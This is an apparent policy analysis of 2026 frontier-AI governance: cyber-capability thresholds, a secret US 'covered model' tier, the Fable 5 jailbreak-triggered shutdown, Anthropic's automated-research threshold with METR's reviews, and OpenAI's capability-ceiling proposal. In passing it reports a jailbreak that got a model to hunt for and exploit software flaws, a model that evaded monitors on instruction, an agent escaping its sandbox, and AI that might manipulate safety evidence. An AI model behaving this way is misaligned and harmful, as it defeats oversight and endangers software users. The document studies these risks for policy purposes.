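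OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and came close to matching it. GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's trend, and it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. By then AISI also had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. Anthropic may therefore have kept a lead, but not one large enough to put its model in a separate class.

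Two companies were above the trend at once, so the evidence fits a general acceleration better than a tier that began with Mythos. AISI thought it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Mythos 5, two months later, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which gives some support to an isolated break. OpenAI's announcement in September that Astra had reached Critical supports a faster trend.

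Restricting Mythos Preview may still have been sensible, since the aim was only to buy time, but the time it bought was short. On the Epoch index for cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored just below GPT-5.5. If that index is a fair guide, then about six months after the announcement anyone could download a model nearly as good at hacking as the first version of Mythos Preview. How much the delay helped depends on how many flaws software makers repaired in those months, and Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 counts only the flaws its partners had found.

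## The "covered frontier model" in United States policy

Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview. Two months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the US government a part in such decisions and created a capability tier called the "covered frontier model". A model belongs to this tier if its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The thresholds in state laws and company policies are public, though they can be vague.

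### What Section 3 sets up

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. The NSA breaks codes and gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

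Their first task was to design a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The NSA director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Cyber ability is the only criterion, so a model that could design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would be outside the tier.

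The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, because Section 2 of the order tells agencies to help get covered models to them where appropriate.

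Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, though some press reports described it as a wait before public release. It also notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners can have a model to themselves. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027, the government's access could begin on 30 January, and the public might get the model in April or not at all.

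An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The paper also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the agencies finish testing, or while they still disagree with the developer about what needs fixing. The order does not provide for either case.

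Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government first restricted models ten days after the order, before the classified tests were due. The Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role in Section 3, imposed the restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the department sent the letter.

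Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21pm on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

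The cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which got Fable 5 to identify software flaws its filters should have kept it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that the result was ordinary. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

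Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its models back. Still, its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing against it. The best defence of the directive is that officials may have worried more about the filters than about the flaws. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a gap in the filters could have been the first sign of a way to reach the hacking abilities they block. That would justify a quick investigation, but it is harder to see why it justified a ban based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

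Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. On 26 June, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nineteen days offline. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for government research.

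Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that governments would have an agreed standard for when to act. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

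The legal basis of the directive is still partly a guess, because the government has not published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but never one this broad. This power predates Executive Order 14409, and the order's disclaimer about licences does not limit it because the disclaimer covers only Section 3.

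### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned a general release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies.

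OpenAI described this as a voluntary step and the quickest way to a wide release. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI had already judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, to be below its Critical level in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not complete an attack by itself. In June, then, the government wanted a restricted release for a model that OpenAI's framework did not put in the highest tier. That could mean that the federal threshold is lower than OpenAI's, or that officials were acting without a threshold, since the federal framework was still five weeks from completion.

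### What is known about the covered models

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with technology companies the next day and had no plans to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*.

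Neither an official list of covered models nor the threshold has appeared since, so public knowledge of the policy comes from remarks and leaks. In August, people familiar with the policy told reporters that it focuses on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

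The most informative account so far is VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, from December (VandeHei, 2026). He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He cites anonymous sources and does not name the models or explain what a rejection involves. If the account is right, companies have built models that the public has never heard of and the government has kept from release.

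VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

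The tier probably includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI declared Critical in cybersecurity, and the latest Mythos models. A threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" that left out either would be very odd. The hypothetical model Harrier, which would be High under OpenAI's framework, is a borderline case, and nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the NSA would cover it.

### The exemption for open models

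The framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models tend to be cheaper and have been less capable than the best closed ones.

Weaker ability is a poor reason for an exemption, though. Models below the threshold aren't covered, so the exemption affects only open models above it. Review would also be most useful for those models, because nobody can recall published weights or keep filters on them. In the earlier example, Harrier did three times as much damage with published weights as it did as an online service. Under the reported rule, its developer could avoid review by choosing the more dangerous form of release.

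There are better arguments for the exemption. Small developers may not have the staff to handle classified testing, and American open models compete with Chinese ones that no American review can delay. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the whole framework as an attempt to control security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. These arguments are reasonable while open models are well behind. If they remain six to seven months behind in hacking ability, an open model will match GPT-5.6 Sol in that area around the turn of the year.

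China's own controls on access depend instead on a service's audience and likely influence. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. These duties do not apply to a company that offers nothing to the public in China. The measures contain no test of hacking ability, so they do not single out the strongest models, and they offer little control over a model once its developer has published the weights.

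### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate set of promises with President Trump, though the White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

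The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some in December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
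| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

These promises are voluntary too, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, whereas the executive order applies to particular models, so Meta and Nvidia have to hire auditors whether or not the NSA designates any of their models as covered. A company that did not sign has no obligations under the accord, even if it builds a model as good at hacking as Astra.

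The deadlines should at least let outsiders check by February whether six auditors exist, whereas no one can establish even that much about the covered tier.

### The argument over a secret threshold

The order does not explain why the tests must be classified, and VandeHei found it unclear why the administration keeps the wider review secret. One possible reason is that a realistic hacking test may contain unpatched flaws or reveal which American systems the NSA considers weak. Another is that developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold.

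The encryption work is the strongest example. If a public threshold mentioned a particular kind of code-breaking, other governments would learn that the method was worth pursuing. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials already fear China could steal the companies' results.

Critics complain that companies do not know what the tests check for, though few want the government to publish the tests themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Officials had not yet finished the framework, so this may be less true of the administration now.

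Suppose Harrier's developer is deciding whether to spend another month training the model to hack. It can read OpenAI's definition of High and predict fairly well where the new version would fall. Under the federal scheme, it has to ask the government. The order does allow it to ask about a model still in development, and the government may share its assessments with developers, which partly answers the objection. But this helps newcomers less than a large developer that has already submitted five models and can estimate the threshold from those verdicts.

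Twenty-eight organizations made a similar point to the president in September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally oppose regulation, and Public Citizen, which generally favours it. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but want it to publish the standards and how the process works.

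### Whether a voluntary scheme works as a licence

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from the sequence of events. The order promised that there would be no licences. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic's best models offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back its own launch when officials asked, and it went ahead once they approved. No single step amounts to a licence, in the Center's view, but together they do, because every developer now knows what refusing might cost. (Conner, who raised the open questions in October, also wrote this article, so the two pieces are one voice.)

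The counterargument is that the government has not punished anyone for staying out of the framework. The directive to Anthropic concerned a jailbreak, and OpenAI agreed to a delay of less than two weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns instead that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Both readings were plausible in July, but VandeHei's report that several models were rejected makes the first more convincing, since a company can ignore a rejection only if the process really is voluntary. The scheme is harsher than an ordinary licence in one respect, because licence applicants can normally read the conditions and can appeal if they meet them and are still refused.

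That lack of conditions also makes favouritism hard to detect. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. The June directive therefore looked to some people like a continuation of that dispute, which allies of the administration deny. Outsiders cannot settle this while the reasons for the directive are secret. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

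Large developers may mind the arrangement less than their complaints suggest. According to Just Security's analysis of the order, leading companies gain from it because they help write the rules and can present themselves as the government's trusted partners while competitors are left out. This is speculation about motives, but it fits the order's text, which directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else.

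### Proposals for a public first screen

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, bases her proposal on export controls. For decades, the US government has published simple technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software or the speed of a processor, so that companies could work out their obligations, but has kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes the same division for AI. Developers would use a public screen, based on computing power or stated abilities, to learn whether a model is due for review, and classified tests would then decide the outcome.

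A screen set at 10^26 FLOP would miss Harrier, but one based on a stated ability, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, would catch it. Publishing that ability would reveal very little, since OpenAI already publishes a similar definition. Any public threshold also needs regular revision, as the old limits on computer speed did, and De Mooy would give officials the authority to update it.

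She would also limit the length of each review and let the developer release the model when time ran out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Each review would end in one of a fixed list of outcomes, from "proceed" to "restriction", with written reasons and a right of appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Automatic release is the riskiest of these ideas, because a dangerous model could get out if the testers were slow. But without some consequence for missing a deadline, the agencies would have little reason to meet it.

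The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

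### Bills in Congress

Some of these changes would need a law, and members of Congress have several drafts:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft as of July, covers transparency, independent audits and security testing. De Mooy reports that it uses a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.
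- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.
- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are, according to the Center for American Progress, early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the government's power to restrict models.

The first draft would bring back the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but a company could work out in advance whether the law applied to it. The Center for American Progress would go further and let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

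Anthropic wants something similar. On the day it took Fable 5 offline, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

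## The threshold of automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a separate threshold for automated AI research, at or near the top of their frameworks. It is the only one of Anthropic's four thresholds that a model must reach to count as "highly capable", and Google DeepMind recommends its strongest security for AI that can fully automate AI research. The US government's tests for covered frontier models, by contrast, measure only hacking ability.

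The threshold ranks so high because automated research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that such research could speed up AI progress so much that all the policy's other threats would develop very quickly. Suppose a company expects that in two years it will have a model that can replace weapons specialists, and it needs 18 months to build adequate security for that model. If AI progress doubles in speed, the model arrives after one year, six months before the security is ready. AI could help with the security work too, but vetting staff and installing hardware would probably not go twice as fast.

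Anthropic's February Risk Report describes two further dangers. People who control such a system could upset the balance of power within or between countries, and a system with dangerous goals could cause a catastrophe by itself.

Formally, Anthropic's threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. The company tests only AI research for now, because models are probably strongest there and their ability there is easier to assess. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that AI research will probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but criticizes Anthropic for not explicitly arguing for this. If a model learned to automate weapons research first, tests of AI research might not reveal it.

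### Replacement or acceleration

One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the models could cost up to $5 billion a year. Google DeepMind's automation level requires a cost similar to that of human researchers, so Anthropic's rule is looser on cost. That seems sensible, since a company might pay extra for researchers it can copy quickly.

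The replacement test is also strict in requiring the models to replace the entire research staff. METR gives the example of AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people still choose the direction of research. Such a system would fail the replacement test but could speed up AI progress enormously.

The other way to cross the threshold is "dramatic acceleration". AI progress must have doubled in speed, or Anthropic must expect it to, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

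In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, a company in a normal year triples both the compute it uses for training and the efficiency of its methods, so its "effective" scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that achieves a factor of 81 in one year has doubled its rate of progress. A factor of 18 would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because growth compounds from year to year.

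### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the gap between the two gains could be large. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

Better methods are only one source of progress, and the other is more compute. If compute still only triples each year, efficiency must grow by a factor of 27 to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company has to improve its methods three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone does not produce results at the same speed. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally. In that model, the speed at which methods improve rises with the square root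 of the researchers' speed. Applied to Anthropic's example, it gives:

| Researchers' speed | Speed at which methods improve | Growth in effective scale per year | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 9 | Normal |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 14 | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 27 | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 81 | 2 times |

Doubling every researcher's speed therefore raises the overall rate by only about a fifth.

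Cotra estimates that doubling progress would at first require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. The required speed-up then grows, because a faster company uses up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates that it will be about ten times by late 2026, but stresses how uncertain this is. At that speed, each researcher would do ten days of work each day. This would be worth much more than having ten times the staff, since people in a large team get in each other's way.

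Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits her estimate well. But METR's earlier trials with software developers cast doubt on whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

The amount of code employees produce is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that if each line was as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as fast under every economic model he used. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI may well write longer code than people do. Even if he is right, a researcher speed-up of just over two times would leave Anthropic far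 below its own threshold.

### Whether the bar moved

Anthropic has defined this threshold in three ways in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* contains the original definition, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* contains the first revision.

| Version | In force from | What crosses the threshold | Comparison for the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
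| 3.1 | 2 April | Replacement of the research staff, or a doubled rate because of automation | The rate expected without significant AI help |
| 3.4 | 8 July | The same two routes | The rate expected without significant AI help, and also the fastest earlier rate sustained over at least three model generations |

The April version bases the threshold on how fast AI is improving instead of what a model could do. Anthropic called that month's text changes minor in its log of updates, but described this one as partly substantive in the policy's changelog. It is hard to judge whether the change raised or lowered the threshold, because nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI.

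The July version set a higher threshold. The Epoch index can illustrate this, although Anthropic does not have to use it. Suppose that the index's recent rise of about 14 points a year counts as the fastest earlier rate, that progress without AI would now slow to 9 points a year, and that automation raises it to 20. Under the April wording, the threshold would be 18 points a year, twice the rate without AI, so Anthropic would have crossed it. Under the July wording, progress must also be twice the earlier rate of 14, so the threshold would be 28 and Anthropic would not have crossed it.

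Anthropic made the change for cases like this one. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If overall progress is steady or slowing, AI may only be making up for something else that is getting harder, and there is less reason to expect progress to speed up.

This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it leaves a gap. A company in this position already depends on AI for more than half of its progress, so a model with bad goals would have many chances to interfere with the next model. Progress could also speed up suddenly if a bottleneck were removed, for example because the company bought much more computing power. The sabotage threshold covers part of the danger but does not trigger the promises that apply to a highly capable model.

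The July threshold is also harder to cross because it requires a trend that "seems likely" to cause more acceleration, while the April version required only one that "could".

### METR's review of the February report

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research in key fields and rated the risk "very low". Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

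METR concluded that the survey was poor evidence. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. The survey also had ASL-4 in its title, an opening statement that Anthropic would use the results to rule that level in or out, and a table of questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage employees to understate the model's abilities.

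Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five, but not the others, to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report.

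METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, while a partly automated laboratory might also speed up progress dramatically. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It eventually agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests and several months of public use had produced no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a key field.

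That kind of reassurance comes late, and it is not available for a model that a company does not release. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review, but it did not use that right and removed nothing.

### The August report and Model 2

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed the model, which it called Model 2, in its second Risk Report. It had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff already used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

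吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the results of CoBench, an internal test built from 449 real problems in Anthropic's research and development:

| System | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's minimum estimate for a system that could replace its technical staff | 85% |

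The 22-point gap supports Anthropic's view that Model 2 could not replace its staff. But Mythos 5 did worse on this test than the older Mythos Preview, even though it scored higher on Anthropic's general index, so the test is not a precise guide to progress. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on that index, with a wide margin of error.

By then, Claude had written the great majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but the overall pace was less than twice what it would have been without AI. By that estimate, the company had not met the acceleration test under the April wording either, so its July change did not affect the result.

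新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than in February. Anthropic said that its most concrete tests were saturated and that it was seeing early signs of acceleration. It also said that its models had not replaced its researchers, "especially" the more senior ones, which leaves open how much junior work the models had taken over.

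In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

### A doubled rate at Anthropic

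On the same day, METR published a deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR data on training runs, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the finding that abilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

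In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The public evidence is inconclusive, ranging from well below a doubling to well above one.

The choice of baseline adds to the doubt. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models. The best scores on the Epoch index rose more than twice as fast after those models appeared as before. If Anthropic's models followed a similar path, the slow months at the start pull the average below the company's fastest earlier rate. Version 3.4 requires twice the fastest rate, so twice the average would not be enough. Cotra describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, which would avoid most of this problem.

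The stronger evidence may be in material the public cannot read. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

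According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up the next by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One year of data from one company, most of it redacted, is too little to establish this. The data are still a good reason to prepare for the possibility, because the pace surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

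### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

Even with this finding, AI may be doing a large share of the work while other parts of research get harder, so that the overall rate of progress stays the same. Google DeepMind's acceleration level, like Anthropic's July wording, would not be met in that case, because it requires progress to be substantially faster than in the past.

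OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical are much farther apart than a single doubling. If Anthropic's researchers really work ten times as fast, the company would very probably meet the test for High, which is help equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. One route to Critical requires producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time, which is five times the old rate if each generation is as large a step as before. At that rate, effective scale in Anthropic's example would grow by a factor of about 59,000 in a year (9 to the fifth power) instead of 81. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and remain far below this version of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has been saying, but METR measured only Anthropic.

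### Whether anyone would notice in time

A change in the rate of progress becomes visible only after it has lasted for a while. Suppose the best score on the Epoch index normally rises by 14 points a year and the rate then doubles. After three months, the best model will be 3.5 points above the old trend. The margin of error for a leading model has been about 3 points in either direction, so this is roughly the earliest that anyone could detect the change from one score. By then, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in six months.

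Anthropic can act before it observes a doubling, because the policy also covers expected rates. It also sees its internal models before anyone else does. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Adding the newest of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

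Outside checks have come later still. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold came almost four months after the date it concerned. Better tests of the models themselves would help, but Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

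The cause of a large acceleration has to be established separately, because it could be a new method, as it was with reasoning models, or extra computing power or staff. Cotra writes that several causes may have started the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but that METR attributes most of what now sustains it to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The policy requires only that automation plausibly played a substantial role, which is a sensible standard for a warning, since proof would take too long.

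Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Saying yes would trigger its promises on outside review and delay, which gives it a reason to say no. But 吕 sees the disclosure of Model 2 shortly before the stock-market listing as a signal to investors that Anthropic is still ahead, so the company could also benefit from appearing close to the threshold. These motives do not reliably cancel out, and METR's access is the best available check on them.

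Anthropic's policy also notes that AI systems at this level of ability might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of misaligned AI. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer is safe.

METR has recommended that Anthropic report earlier indicators, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on different parts of research. If Anthropic had set a lower threshold of 1.5 times the normal rate of progress, as version 3.4 allows, it would have had a clear reason to act in September 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR reported a doubling.

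## Proposals for a ceiling on capability

A developer that crosses a threshold in a law or company framework has to add safeguards or file reports and can then continue, as OpenAI did when it released Astra at its Critical level. Under a ceiling, no developer may build a system above the limit until some outside condition is met, however good its own safeguards are. Campaigners have long asked for ceilings, and on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a form of one.

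### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, which they see as a reason both to keep building it and to set that limit.

The essay's first principle is that the limits should evolve. They could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The second principle is that labs should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

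Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but no model can exceed the limit until someone chooses a number for it. The second principle would also let a lab declare its own safeguards sufficient and continue, much as it can now.

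Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a firmer version in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would commit to common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A lab could not get past a limit just by adding filters to its own product. Pachocki did not specify the milestone, but a demanding one might already be out of reach, since Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to.

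OpenAI wants every lab to accept the same limits, because careful labs would otherwise fall behind. Constantin reports that an agent broke out of its sandbox at OpenAI, and that in September the company suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models. Altman and Brockman call this "a real competitive cost".

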